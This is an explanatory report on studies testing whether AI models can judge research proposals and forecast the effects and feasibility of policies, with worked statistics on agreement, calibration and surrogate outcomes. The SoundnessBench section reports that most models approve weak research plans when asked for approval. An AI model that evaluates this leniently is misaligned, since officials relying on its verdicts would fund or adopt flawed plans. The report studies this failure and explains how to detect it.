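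### Ten minutes per proposal

Some readers of the study objected that both the researchers and the models had too little time and information to form a considered opinion. For every 15 proposals, the researchers had 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in discussion, or ten minutes per proposal. The models worked only from the text they were given and did not search the literature. Funding panels and ministries can usually spend more than ten minutes on a serious proposal, so the test is better evidence about first impressions than about careful review.

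The comparison is also uneven, because the researchers had talked to a colleague and the models had not. Before discussion, even researchers' strongly confident verdicts with a two-point gap matched those of held-out researchers on only 59 percent of different-question pairs and 46 percent of same-question pairs. A researcher working alone agreed with colleagues about as often as Fable 5 agreed with the benchmark, although the sets of pairs differ. TASTE is therefore evidence that models do worse than researchers who have discussed the proposals with a colleague, but not that they do worse than a researcher reading alone.

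Discussion between partners improved their agreement with held-out researchers, but averaging their original scores did not. With averaged scores, agreement was 57 percent, slightly below the 59 percent for strongly confident researchers before discussion. The partners must have learned something from each other's reasons. It would be worth testing whether AI graders improve similarly when two models argue about a pair, or when one model can look up earlier work.

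### How expert disagreement limits the test

If experts often disagree, even a perfect grader cannot match them very often. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each expert independently picks it with probability *p*. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

a = p² + (1 − p)²

which gives

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

At TASTE's initial agreement of 53 percent, *p* is about 0.62. A perfect grader marked against those first verdicts would have scored only about 62 percent, and distinguishing it from a mediocre one would have taken a very large sample. At 77 percent agreement, *p* is about 0.87, so a perfect grader could score roughly 87 percent on the final benchmark. The 77 percent figure is therefore a human baseline that a grader could exceed. By the same reasoning, a grader that scored 60 percent would be picking the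 better proposal about 64 percent of the time.

These figures are rough because they treat all experts as equally good and all pairs as equally hard. They also assume that experts make mistakes independently, and this assumption matters most. If the experts all favor a fashionable topic, they will agree with each other more often without being right more often. The formula would then overstate their accuracy, and a grader that ignored the topic's popularity would get a lower score for doing so.

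Baig and colleagues made the test usable by keeping only the cases where an expert was sure and saw a large difference. This was probably the only workable choice, but it leaves close decisions out of the benchmark. Researchers with weak or medium confidence agreed with their held-out colleagues no more often than chance, even after discussion, so expert agreement can't be used to measure how well a grader handles those cases. They may be the ones where an official wants help, since an obviously bad proposal doesn't need a second opinion.

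Fable 5 sorted 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions by main cause. About 37 percent came from problems that more care or better information could fix: a researcher had misread the proposal, the text was confusing, someone didn't know about earlier work, or it was unclear how far a proposal had to answer the question. Another 23 percent reflected different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would carry over to new situations. Experiments could eventually settle many of those. In 21 percent, the researchers weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently, which no experiment would settle.

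Low agreement can also make unequal work look equal. In an earlier round without discussion or confidence ratings, the team asked researchers to choose between AI-written proposals and paraphrased human ones. Each kind won about half the time, but the researchers also agreed with each other only about half the time. They didn't prefer the output of the team's elaborate system to that of a plain language model either. The team attributed the results mostly to noise, so they don't show that AI matched human researchers.

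### Most models approve weak research plans

In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models judge 1,099 research plans one at a time instead of in pairs. The plans came from papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, with the results removed. The models had to decide whether the planned experiments could properly test the hypothesis. Typical flaws include an unfair comparison method or test data that leak into training.

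The labels came from the conference's reviewers, who had scored each paper for soundness. Ho and colleagues used only papers whose reviewers were reasonably confident and nearly agreed, and they dropped those with middle scores. This left 641 sound plans and 458 weak ones.

With an ordinary prompt, twelve models approved 91.8 percent of the sound plans on average, but also 74.0 percent of the weak ones. When Ho and colleagues told the models to reject a plan unless it was clearly strong, approval fell to 36.2 percent for sound plans and 19.9 percent for weak ones.

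The stricter prompt made the models reject more plans but did not make them better at telling sound plans from weak ones. The average of the share of sound plans approved and the share of weak plans rejected was 59 percent with the ordinary prompt and 58 percent with the strict one, where guessing would give 50. The effect varied widely between models. GPT-5.4 was the best of the twelve with the ordinary prompt but rejected every plan with the strict one, while Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 63 to 69 percent.

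If a funder had 100 plans and 20 were sound, the ordinary prompt, at the average rates, would approve 18 sound plans and 59 weak ones. The strict prompt would approve 7 sound plans and 16 weak ones. The ordinary prompt would therefore be little use as a filter, and the strict prompt would reject most of the sound plans.

The reviewers had seen complete papers, including results, so some plans may have earned low scores for faults that the plan itself did not reveal. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the plans from the same text the models received. The models approved 64.8 percent of the plans that these researchers judged unsound. The reviewers' scores probably explain part of the models' apparent leniency, but most of it remains. The leniency also persisted when the grader looked up relevant literature, so adding search to a test like TASTE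 may not help much. All twelve models are older than the current best.

### Learning taste from journals

Developers can train a model on a field's past decisions instead of describing good judgment in a rubric. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, did this with journal publications. They reduced published articles to short pitches containing only the research question and the theory, and asked graders to place each pitch in one of four tiers. The correct tier was that of the journal that had published the article. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

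For 120 pitches in management research, the results were:

| Grader | Percent correct |
|---|---|
| Average of 11 leading language models | 31.1 |
| Majority vote of journal editors and board members | 41.6 |
| Best model trained on journal outcomes | 59.2 |

The best of the trained models was Qwen3-4B, a small model that learned from about 4,500 other management pitches. Models trained the same way also beat the leading general models in seven other fields. Their best results ranged from 85.5 percent in psychology to 55.0 percent in public administration, which is probably the field closest to policy.

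The small model was better than journal editors at predicting where an article had appeared, but this doesn't show that it judges ideas better. The pitches left out the methods and results, which editors can see when they make a real decision. Agreement within the human panels was also extremely low, with a multi-rater kappa between 0.03 and 0.05, so a majority vote of about three editors per pitch reflected little shared judgment.

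Gong and colleagues describe a journal's standing as only a proxy for quality. They argue that the models learned more than surface cues, partly because different models trained on the same records all improved and did better or worse in the same fields. That shows a real pattern in what journals publish, but the models would also converge if they had all learned which topics and theories were in fashion. An idea that top journals ignored for a decade and then embraced would help test whether the models learned more than fashion, since a model that had learned only fashion would have given it a low grade at first.

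A similar problem arises when AI systems write proposals instead of grading them. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the literature up to 2025 and scored their proposals by how closely they matched what researchers published in 2026, so an excellent proposal would score poorly if nobody pursued it that year. The models' proposals matched the researchers' work in broad direction but much less well in concrete approaches.

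Models look much stronger when they are judged by experimental results instead of expert preferences. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models design a series of machine-learning experiments while a separate coding agent ran them and reported back. It scored each model on how much computing it needed to reach a given result. The best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt on each task, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This is compatible with TASTE, because Sherburn's models could try something, see the result and change course, while a model grading a proposal gets one look and no feedback. Still, it suggests that a model that agrees only weakly with experts on proposals may not be generally poor at research decisions.

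### From research proposals to policy

None of these studies asked policy experts to choose between policies, and policy is harder to judge in some ways. The researchers in TASTE were judging projects for the same programme, with the same budget and the same broad aim of making AI safer, yet they traced about a fifth of their disagreements to different priorities. A trade union, a technology company and a finance ministry would disagree far more about a law on AI, so a grader's score would depend heavily on who sat on the panel.

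Some preferences may not transfer to policy at all. The TASTE researchers favoured newer ideas, and their rubric required them to penalise work that repeated a well-known paper. A legislature often has good reason to prefer a policy that another country has already tried. A model trained to match the researchers could wrongly favour novelty in policy advice.

In political economy, Hall and Myers (2026) report in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models design better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly fail to pick better questions. They tested models as authors, not graders. If grading follows the same pattern, a model may be more useful for criticising a plan for evaluating a policy than for deciding which problem deserves attention.

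The leniency that Ho and colleagues found seems the result most likely to carry over, because it came from how a model responds to requests for approval. An official who asks a chatbot whether a plan is sound should expect a yes, and should not assume that a harsher prompt will fix this. The official can check for leniency by including a few plans with known flaws and counting how many the model approves.

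An agency testing a grader on its own proposals could copy TASTE's method of solo scoring, discussion and comparison with people outside the discussion. It should first measure how often its experts agree with each other. It would need about 200 independent pairs to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a grader that is right 60 percent of the time from one that guesses. TASTE took about 90 hours of researchers' time to produce 92 pairs that were not fully independent, so the agency should plan for more than 200 hours.

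## Can AI systems predict whether a policy is feasible and what it will do?

Forecasts of a policy's effects are easier to check than experts' preferences, because researchers sometimes later measure what happened. Experts' preferences can't show whether a policy works.

### Forecasting the results of trials

Economists often register a trial before they run it, stating whom they will treat and what they will measure. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave language models such registrations and asked them to predict the size of each effect. The trials tested interventions such as tutoring software, support for job seekers and incentives to take HIV medication. To keep the models from recalling results, Vivalt tested each one only on papers released after its *knowledge cutoff*, the date its training data end.

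The models had only the supplied text and could not search the web. Claude Opus 5 wrote the questions from the registrations and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reviewed them, and neither saw the results. This produced 14,103 questions, but the papers often reported no number that matched a question closely enough. The main sample contains 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

Vivalt measured errors in *standard deviations*, which describe how widely an outcome varies from person to person, so that errors for test scores and incomes could be compared on a common scale. GPT-6 Astra, which has a cutoff at the end of April 2026, answered the 862 questions from 21 papers released from May onwards. Its median absolute error was 0.053 standard deviations. That is 0.8 points on a test whose scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, or about 2.7 percentage points for a yes-or-no outcome that half of people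 reach, such as finding a job.

These errors are less impressive than they sound, because most of the effects were small. Vivalt therefore compared the model with two crude forecasts, one that every effect is zero and another that every effect equals the average in the other papers. The comparison uses *mean squared error*, the average of the squared errors, which penalises large errors heavily.

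| Mean squared error, papers from May 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Average of other papers | Always zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each paper counts equally | 0.021 | 0.035 | 0.040 |
| Each question counts equally | 0.016 | 0.025 | 0.026 |
| Each paper counts equally, sampling noise removed | 0.015 | 0.032 | 0.038 |

In the first row, the model's squared error is 47 percent lower than the error from always predicting no effect. Taking the square root gives a typical miss of about 0.15 standard deviations, down from 0.20. The reduction in squared error is 36 percent if each question counts equally. It is 62 percent after Vivalt subtracts the random noise in the trial results, which no forecaster could predict, but that row covers only the 538 questions with enough information to make the correction.

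A few papers account for much of the remaining error. Dropping any single paper leaves Astra's average error between 0.018 and 0.022, so the average doesn't depend on any one of them. But a model that is usually close can still be far off on a particular policy, and a low average error doesn't help an official deciding on that policy.

The ranges given with the forecasts provided some warning of this. Each range was meant to contain the result 80 percent of the time. The ranges contained between 74.7 and 82.9 percent of results for five of the six models, but only 65.3 percent for GPT-5.1. Wider ranges were also associated with larger errors, so an official can use the width to decide which forecasts to distrust.

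### Could the models have seen the answers?

Results can leak before a paper appears, for example through seminar abstracts, slides or press interviews. Vivalt searched for such leaks and excluded any paper with a disclosed result. Vivalt also asked the models to report any result they recalled. They reported none from the papers that Vivalt kept but recognised some from the excluded papers, which suggests that asking can catch at least some leaks. Vivalt then removed up to half of the papers, starting with those each model had forecast best, and every model still beat the average of the other papers.

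Some registrations included pilot results, which the models could legitimately use in their predictions. Three papers with such registrations supplied 611 of the 862 questions in the May sample. One plan, for a study of racial discrimination in nursing-home admissions, reported gaps of 15, 11 and 20 percentage points from its pilot. Without these three papers, Astra's error rises only slightly, from 0.021 to 0.023, compared with 0.044 for always predicting zero.

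It is less clear that the model beats a good review of existing evidence. Vivalt took an older collection of development studies and predicted each study's result from the others that had tested the same intervention on the same outcome. The mean squared error was 0.095. But effects in the older collection were larger, and rescaling them to match the new papers cuts the error to 0.035. The difference between 0.035 and Astra's 0.021 could be due to chance (p = 0.12). The model's advantage is probably greatest for policies that nobody has studied, because there is no evidence to review.

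### How well do people forecast the same kind of result?

Vivalt did not put the questions to human forecasters, but people have forecast similar ones many times. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analyses 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects, 66 of which had produced results. The average forecast was quite informative, but people expected larger effects than the studies found. Academics did slightly better than others, expertise in the particular field did not help, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) reports that behavioural scientists also overestimated effects, and that their predictions never consistently beat those of simple rules and were often worse.

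The experts a ministry would normally consult may therefore be fairly easy for a model to outperform. The Social Science Prediction Platform, which collected the 53,298 forecasts, recommends pooling several people's forecasts, shrinking them towards realistic benchmarks and giving more weight to people with a good record. Shrinking would probably help models a little too, because when Astra's forecast was 0.10 standard deviations higher, the result was only about 0.086 higher on average.

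GPT-4, now a very old model, predicted the results of social science experiments about as well as pooled human forecasts did. *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) used it to simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments, then compared the simulated effects with the real ones. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, gives the correlation as 0.85. GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects, which is compatible with a high correlation, because a forecaster who doubled every true effect would have a correlation of 1. Its correlations were lower on 15 "megastudies", which test many treatments at once, but still comparable to those of pooled experts.

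*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in three foreign-policy experiments. Simulated participants' responses matched the direction of the effects but not always their size. Knowing the direction may be enough to choose which ideas to test, but comparing a policy's benefits with its cost requires knowing the size.

Models have quickly caught up with the best human forecasters at predicting ordinary events, such as elections and conflicts. In mid-2025, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* still found them well behind experts. By July 2026, they had probably matched "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records, according to a Forecasting Research Institute analysis that Vivalt cites. Forecasting whether a policy's target will be met is similar to predicting these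 events, but forecasting how much of the change the policy caused is a different task.

### Findings the models had probably read about

*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (Yanjie He, 2026) tested four models on the known effects of 40 past policies. Each model answered each question ten times under each of five prompts, for 8,000 trials in all. The models were right 79.6 percent of the time overall, ranging from 67.6 percent for GPT-4.1 to 96.3 percent for GPT-5.2.

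That overall figure combines two question formats, one much harder than the other. On 14 yes-or-no questions, the models scored 98.7 percent, but the correct answer to at least 13 of them was no, so a model that always answered no would have scored about 93 percent. On the other 26, the models had to choose between an increase, a decrease and no significant change, and they scored 69.3 percent, while random guessing would score about 33 percent.

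The prompt mattered as much as the model:

| Prompt | All questions, % correct | Direction questions, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| List the causal channels and confounders, then predict | 96.1 | 94.0 |
| Think step by step | 95.5 | 93.1 |
| Plain question | 80.8 | 72.0 |
| Answer as an experienced econometrician | 68.6 | 53.3 |
| Plain question plus a false analyst consensus of "no effect" | 57.1 | 34.2 |

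A false claim about what analysts believed reduced the models' accuracy on direction to chance. Telling the models to act as an expert also made them less accurate, largely because they then answered "no significant change" too often. Taking the majority of ten answers to the same question raised overall accuracy only from 79.6 to 80.5 percent, because the models tended to repeat the same mistakes.

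Yanjie He deliberately chose prominent studies that were likely to be in the training data, so the scores reflect both memory and reasoning and are weak evidence of how well the models would predict the effects of new policies. Memory doesn't fully explain the scores, though. The models were right only 39 percent of the time about one of the best-known findings in behavioural economics, that fining parents who collect their children late from daycare made more of them late. Accuracy also had no detectable relation to how often a study had been cited.

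The paper's explanation is that intuition overrides what the models know, but the evidence for this is mixed. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models did about as well on direction questions with counter-intuitive findings (69 percent) as on those with obvious ones (68.2 percent). They did better on the obvious findings only when they reasoned step by step, which added 26.7 points on those and 13.8 on the counter-intuitive ones. Only eight of the direction questions were counter-intuitive, and researchers still dispute the benchmark's answer to one of the hardest, whether laws allowing people to carry concealed handguns increase violent crime.

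### New rules on a social network

A change to a social network's rules resembles a new law more closely than most trials do, because it can apply to everyone at once. In *No Note Is an Island*, Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) studied five changes to the system that lets users of Weibo, a Chinese social network, add fact-checks to posts. Under one change, Weibo paid contributors 5 to 50 yuan for each eligible note it approved.

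Four models and 12 human forecasters predicted whether activity would rise, fall or stay about the same. The 40 questions covered four measures, such as the number of notes submitted, over the first two weeks and over days 29 to 90. Fan and colleagues had no unaffected group for comparison, so they projected earlier trends forward and counted activity more than 20 percent above or below the projection as a rise or fall.

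GPT-6 Astra answered 66.7 percent of the questions correctly, and the average person 50.0 percent. The other three models scored between 39.2 and 53.3 percent, so only Astra had a large lead over the average person. That lead is uncertain because all 40 questions concern the same five events. The human figure is also an average of individual scores, and the 12 people might have done better by pooling their answers. The events took place between November 2023 and October 2025, before Astra's knowledge cutoff, so its training data could have included reports of some of their consequences.

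The researchers also used the models to set up simulations of daily activity after each change. The simulated and real series were barely correlated, with averages between −0.10 and 0.16. A platform could perhaps use the directional forecasts to decide whether a rule is worth trying, but the simulations would not help it much to plan how many reviewers it needs each week.

### The parts of feasibility

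A policy has its predicted effect only if someone adopts it and makes it work. "Feasible" therefore covers several separate questions. Take an imaginary national law that requires independent inspectors to test advanced AI systems before release. A grader might estimate:

- **Legal:** a 0.8 probability that the law would survive a challenge in court
- **Political:** a 0.3 probability that the legislature passes it, assuming it is lawful
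- **Administrative:** a 0.6 probability that the agency can hire inspectors and run the scheme, assuming the law passes
- **Technical:** a 0.7 probability that the tests detect the dangers they are meant to find, assuming the agency can run them

The probability that everything works is

0.8 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 0.10

or about 10 percent, even though three of the four parts are more likely than not to succeed. Small errors also build up. If the grader is too optimistic by 0.1 on every part, its estimates would be 0.9, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8, and the total would double to 20 percent.

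Each estimate has to assume that the earlier conditions hold, because the parts affect one another. For example, a legislature might pass the bill only after cutting the agency's budget, which would make the administrative part harder. Multiplying four estimates made separately would miss this.

The right total also depends on who is using it. A company planning for the law needs the 10 percent figure. A legislator deciding whether to vote for it should leave out the political part and use the probability that the law will work if it passes, which is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 34 percent.

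### Will the bill pass?

*Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions of political feasibility on 99 AI bills, of which 38 had been adopted and 61 had failed. It measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of adopted bills and the share of failed bills that a forecaster gets right. Random guessing scores 0.50 on this measure.

A model given a summary of the bill and its provisions scored 0.80. A rule that looked only at whether the bill was before the United States Congress scored 0.86, because Congress passes so few bills. Adding a dated list of events that led up to the bill raised the model's score to 0.89. The list helped only with the 36 percent of bills that had any recorded events, and hindsight may have shaped it. When the researchers checked a sample of such events, 229 of those they kept came from analyses published after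 the bill's date. A system of several cooperating models reached 0.96, but 64 percent of the bills predate the end of these models' training, so the training data may have included many of the outcomes.

A score of 0.89 is also less useful than it looks when almost every bill fails. Of 558 AI-related bills in Congress since 2015, 14 had become law. Suppose a grader correctly identifies 89 percent of the bills that pass and 89 percent of those that fail. It would flag about 12 of the 14 successes along with about 60 failures, so only one in six flagged bills would become law. That might help a lobbyist decide which bills to read closely, but an analyst who treated the flagged bills as likely laws would usually be wrong.

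### Who gains and who loses

Predicting who a policy affects is part of judging whether it is politically feasible, since those groups will support or fight it. Le and colleagues gave three older models 153 policies and asked which of 34 kinds of organisation, such as chipmakers or AI laboratories, each policy would affect, and whether it would help or harm them. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.31 to 0.39 for identifying the affected groups but 0.71 to 0.77 for telling benefit from harm.

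The identification score, F1, combines the share of affected groups a model finds with the share of its answers that are right. In a related test with 12 broader categories, Qwen2.5-72B found 90 percent of the affected groups but had an F1 of only 0.40. These figures imply that only about a quarter of the groups it named were on the reference list. Fine-tuning raised a much smaller model's scores to 0.62 for identifying groups and 0.85 for classifying effects as benefit or harm.

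For the 34 kinds of organisation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 built the reference list by extracting the groups and effects from published commentary. The list records what commentators expected, not what later happened. If commentators overlooked a small charity that the policy would hurt, a model would lose marks for naming it.

The study is also relevant to officials' suggestion to Nesta that AI personas could critique a policy early on. Giving each group its own role-playing agent lowered the benefit-or-harm score by 0.07 to 0.12 compared with asking one model about all the groups at once. Letting the agents read one another's answers and revise their own made almost no difference. Personas may still help officials think of objections, but these results don't suggest that they predict a group's interests more accurately than a single model does.

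### Costs and capacity

People often forecast the costs and benefits of public projects poorly. ENR's *Study: Cost-Benefit Analyses for Projects Are 'Worse than Worthless'* describes research on public works in which average cost overruns ranged from 24 percent for highways to 85 percent for dams. On average, rail projects produced 34 percent less benefit than forecast, and rapid-transit bus projects produced 58 percent less. Exceptions included Denmark's Great Belt toll bridge, which produced 90 percent more benefit than forecast.

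These averages suggest a simple test for any grader of public projects. If planners estimate that a dam will cost £1 billion, adding the average overrun gives £1.85 billion. Having an AI grader read the planning documents is useful only if it predicts final costs better than this adjustment does, just as the models reading bills had to beat the rule about Congress.

Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, left costs and viability to people. Their method scores a package of actions against a harm from AI, such as political manipulation, with a formula that in simplified form reads:

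score = αM − βC + γD

*M* is the reduction in harm, *C* is the cost, *D* is public support, and α, β and γ are weights that the user chooses. A language model rewrites short stories about the harm as though the actions were in force. To estimate *M*, a model aligned with ordinary people's ratings then judges how severe and widespread the harm looks before and after the rewrite. For *C*, the researchers, who included specialists in law and policy, rated each action from 1 (cheap) to 3 (expensive). An action got a 4 if any of them thought it legally or technically infeasible. *D* combines how strongly members of the public agreed with an action and how much priority they gave it.

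The 31 possible actions against political manipulation could be combined into more than two billion packages, so a search program tried some of them and repeatedly recombined the best ones. It chose a few cheap and popular actions when all criteria had equal weight, and many more actions when harm reduction counted most.

The ratings show why support and feasibility need separate scores. Members of the public rated their agreement with government legal action against news organisations that spread fake news at 5.8 out of 7 on average, but at least one specialist judged it infeasible. The harm score comes from stories in which the policy is already in force, so it can't show whether an agency lacks staff or companies would find a way around the rule. Barnett and colleagues say it measures perceived rather than actual harm, and they offer the packages as a starting point for discussion.

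### Can the technology do what the policy assumes?

A law may depend on a technical method that doesn't yet work. *Experiments or Outcomes?* (Mohammadi, Gaur and Ferraro, 2026) tested a skill related to spotting this problem by asking five models, all since superseded, whether scientific claims were feasible. Given only the claim, the models were right 60 to 68 percent of the time.

The researchers then added descriptions of relevant experiments without their results. GPT-5.1 improved from 68 to 70 percent, but the other four models fell to between 53 and 57 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped to 48 percent when it was shown only half of the descriptions. The models scored 64 to 66 percent when they were given the results without the descriptions.

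On a second collection, in which every claim had support in the literature, the same kind of description raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 79 to 98 percent. It also improved the three other models that had got worse on the first collection, while GPT-5.1 stayed at 84 percent. The simplest explanation for both the earlier drop and these gains is that experimental detail made four of the models more likely to answer "feasible", whether or not the claim was feasible.

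If policy graders behave the same way, they would rate a proposal as more feasible just because it includes a long implementation plan. An agency could test this by giving a grader the same weak proposal with and without several pages of plausible procedure. Vivalt found that models tended to forecast better when trial descriptions were longer, but those descriptions specified exactly what researchers would do and measure. Such detail may well help a grader in a way that general reassurance does not.

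### From short trials to national laws

Of the 39 papers that Vivalt first collected, 37 used some form of random assignment. The other two, on school phone bans and on limits on buying sugary drinks with American food assistance, are the closest to ordinary legislation. The drinks study supplied only 14 questions, and its effects were tiny when measured in standard deviations. The models forecast its results well, but a forecast of no effect would have done well too, so the study is a weak test of whether the models understand such laws.

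Trials can miss effects that appear only when everyone gets the policy. Suppose a trial coaches a few hundred job seekers and they find work sooner. Some may have taken jobs that other applicants would have got. If the government then coaches every job seeker in the country, they compete with one another and the benefit shrinks. An AI model could forecast the trial's results perfectly and still be wrong about the national programme.

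Programmes also change as they grow. *How Do Policymakers Update* notes that pilots run by charities often show larger but more uncertain effects, and that expanded versions often do worse. A model that has learned from published trials could predict the same results for a ministry whose staff are less motivated and less closely supervised. An official can partly correct for this by asking the model to forecast the effects of the programme as the ministry would run it, with its actual budget and staff.

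The effects of a law that alters institutions are even harder to forecast, because people respond to it in ways that no trial registration describes. Companies may move, lobby for exemptions or redesign their products to fall outside the law's definitions. A trial registration also fixes the treatment, the people and the outcome in advance, while a bill may leave all three open, and regulators often write the important details after it passes. A grader therefore has to guess what the policy will be before it can forecast what it will do.

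The lack of a control group also makes the forecast hard to score. A forecast that American breach-disclosure laws would cut identity theft by 4 percent would have been too high by Romanosky and colleagues' first estimate and too low by their later one. Vivalt could calculate precise errors because the trials gave fairly clear answers. A similar table for national laws would also reflect disagreements among the researchers who evaluated those laws.

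So the accuracy on trials should carry over best to the parts of a law that resemble a trial. For the 72-hour reporting rule, a grader could reasonably forecast whether a standard form would make reports more complete, or whether reminders would bring them in sooner. But there is no comparable set of past results for forecasting whether the rule will prevent a catastrophe. An official should expect the grader to give a very wide range for that forecast, and should trust the grader less if the range is narrow.

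## How can a grade be tested when the outcome is years away?

A verdict such as "this law would have a high impact" can't be proved wrong, because nobody has defined high impact or set a deadline for it. To test a grader, someone must first turn its verdict into forecasting questions, each with an event, a date and a source that will show whether the event happened. *Resolution* means deciding the answer to a question by a rule fixed in advance.

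For New York's incident-reporting law, "high impact" could become these questions:

| Possible meaning | Question | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The state runs the scheme | Will the office publish its first annual summary by January 31, 2028? | The department's website |
| Developers report incidents | Will that summary count at least ten incidents? | The summary |
| They report on time | Will it show that at least 90 percent of reports met their deadline? | The summary |
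| Disasters become rarer | Will a single AI incident kill or seriously injure more than fifty people by the end of 2036? | An official investigation |

The grader gives a probability for each question in advance, and evaluators calculate its Brier score once the answers are known. The summary might not include the number of late reports, so the question needs a rule for that case, usually that the question is *annulled* and nobody gets a score. The count of ten is an ambiguous sign of success, since more reports could mean more accidents or more honest developers.

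The first three questions could resolve in early 2028. The last question is closest to the law's purpose, but it would resolve nine years later, and a "no" would not show that the law had prevented anything.

### Using early results to stand in for late ones

A *surrogate outcome* is an early measurement that stands in for a result that comes much later. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several of them into one estimate. Researchers first use past records to learn how the early measures *S*, together with people's earlier characteristics *X*, predict the late outcome *Y*:

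h(S, X) = E[Y | S, X]

They then apply that relation to people in a trial of the new policy:

estimated late effect = average h(S, X) with the policy − average h(S, X) without it

Suppose a school system cuts class sizes and wants to know the effect on graduation. In past records, each extra point in maths is associated with a graduation rate 0.4 percentage points higher, and each extra point in reading with one 0.6 percentage points higher. If smaller classes raise maths scores by 5 points and reading scores by 3, the estimated effect is 5 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.6 = 3.8 percentage points. Evaluators could score a grader's forecast against that estimate years before the pupils graduate.

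The estimate is valid under three conditions:

- The people with and without the policy are otherwise comparable, which random assignment ensures.
- Once researchers know someone's early results and earlier characteristics, knowing whether that person got the policy tells them nothing more about the late outcome. This is the *surrogacy* condition.
- The early measures predict the late outcome in the same way in the past records and in the new trial.

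The surrogacy condition fails if smaller classes also improve social skills that raise graduation but don't show up in test scores. Athey and colleagues prove that researchers can't detect this failure from the available data, because no single dataset records both the policy and the late outcome. They can check the method only on older policies whose late outcomes are already known.

Athey and colleagues used early results to predict the long-term effect of a Californian job-training programme. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them using records from three other sites. With six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments, their prediction came close to the effect measured over 36 quarters. They suggest building a library of early measures that have predicted long-term effects for particular kinds of policy.

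Technology companies use a simpler version called *autosurrogates*. As *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) explains, these take the short-run effect on a metric, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor, as the estimate of the long-run effect on that metric. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) checked this approach at Netflix by using 14 days of data to predict effects at day 63. The statistical conclusions matched those from the 63-day data about 95 percent of the time. But even over two months, the early data identified only 65 to 79 percent of the changes that the longer measurement showed to be worth launching.

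The incident-reporting law would probably violate the surrogacy condition. Suppose developers that report problems quickly also have fewer serious accidents in past records, because careful management causes both. A law that forces every developer to report quickly would improve the early measure without making anyone's management more careful, so the index would overstate the law's benefit. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), hidden common causes like this can even produce a *surrogate paradox*, in which the early measure improves while the late outcome gets worse.

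A more basic obstacle is that nobody has past records linking early reporting figures to AI catastrophes, so there is no data from which to learn h(S, X). Records from aviation or cybersecurity might help, but only if the relation between reporting and accidents is the same for AI. Early reporting figures under this law are better for testing forecasts of those figures than for estimating how many disasters the law will prevent.

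### Forecasting with and without the law

A *conditional forecast* gives a probability for an outcome if a legislature adopts a policy, or if it doesn't. In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson proposed using such forecasts to govern. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and speculators would bet on its level with and without each proposed policy. The organiser would cancel the bets whose condition was not met. A policy would become law if the bets clearly indicated that it would raise welfare.

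An official can ask an AI grader for the same pair of forecasts. Only one will ever resolve, and the fact that a law passed also carries information about the world. Here is an invented case in which high and low risk are equally likely:

| | High risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the law passes | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Chance of an incident without the law | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Chance of an incident with the law | 0.40 | 0.05 |

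The law reduces the danger in both situations. But legislators mostly pass it when risk is high, so 80 percent of the cases with the law are high-risk, compared with 20 percent of the cases without it. The correct conditional forecasts are:

with the law: 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.33

without the law: 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.18

A helpful law now looks harmful. To find its real effect, the mix of high and low risk has to be the same on both sides:

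with the law: 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.225

without the law: 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.30

Scoring the forecasts would not reveal the problem. Over many such cases, incidents would follow 33 percent of adoptions and 18 percent of rejections. A grader that answered 0.33 and 0.18 would therefore be perfectly calibrated, with an average Brier score of 0.184. A grader that gave the useful answers, 0.225 and 0.30, would get a worse score of 0.197. Choosing or training graders by these scores would favour the one whose answers mislead legislators.

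Randomised adoption solves this. If a lottery decided whether the law passed, risk would be high in half the cases where it passed and half the cases where it didn't, and the conditional forecasts would be 0.225 and 0.30. Few legislatures would accept a lottery for every law, so in *Decision Selection Bias* Hanson suggests randomly rejecting only about 5 percent of the changes that would otherwise go through.

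A reader of that post asked whether the forecasts would also have to be conditional on the decision being random. In this example they would. If the lottery rejects 5 percent of successful bills, the chance of an incident after any kind of rejection rises only from 0.18 to about 0.19, because most rejections are still ordinary ones. The bills that passed should be compared with those the lottery rejected, which have the same mix of risks. After a lottery rejection, the chance of an incident is 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.42. The chance with the law is 0.33, so this comparison shows the law's benefit again.

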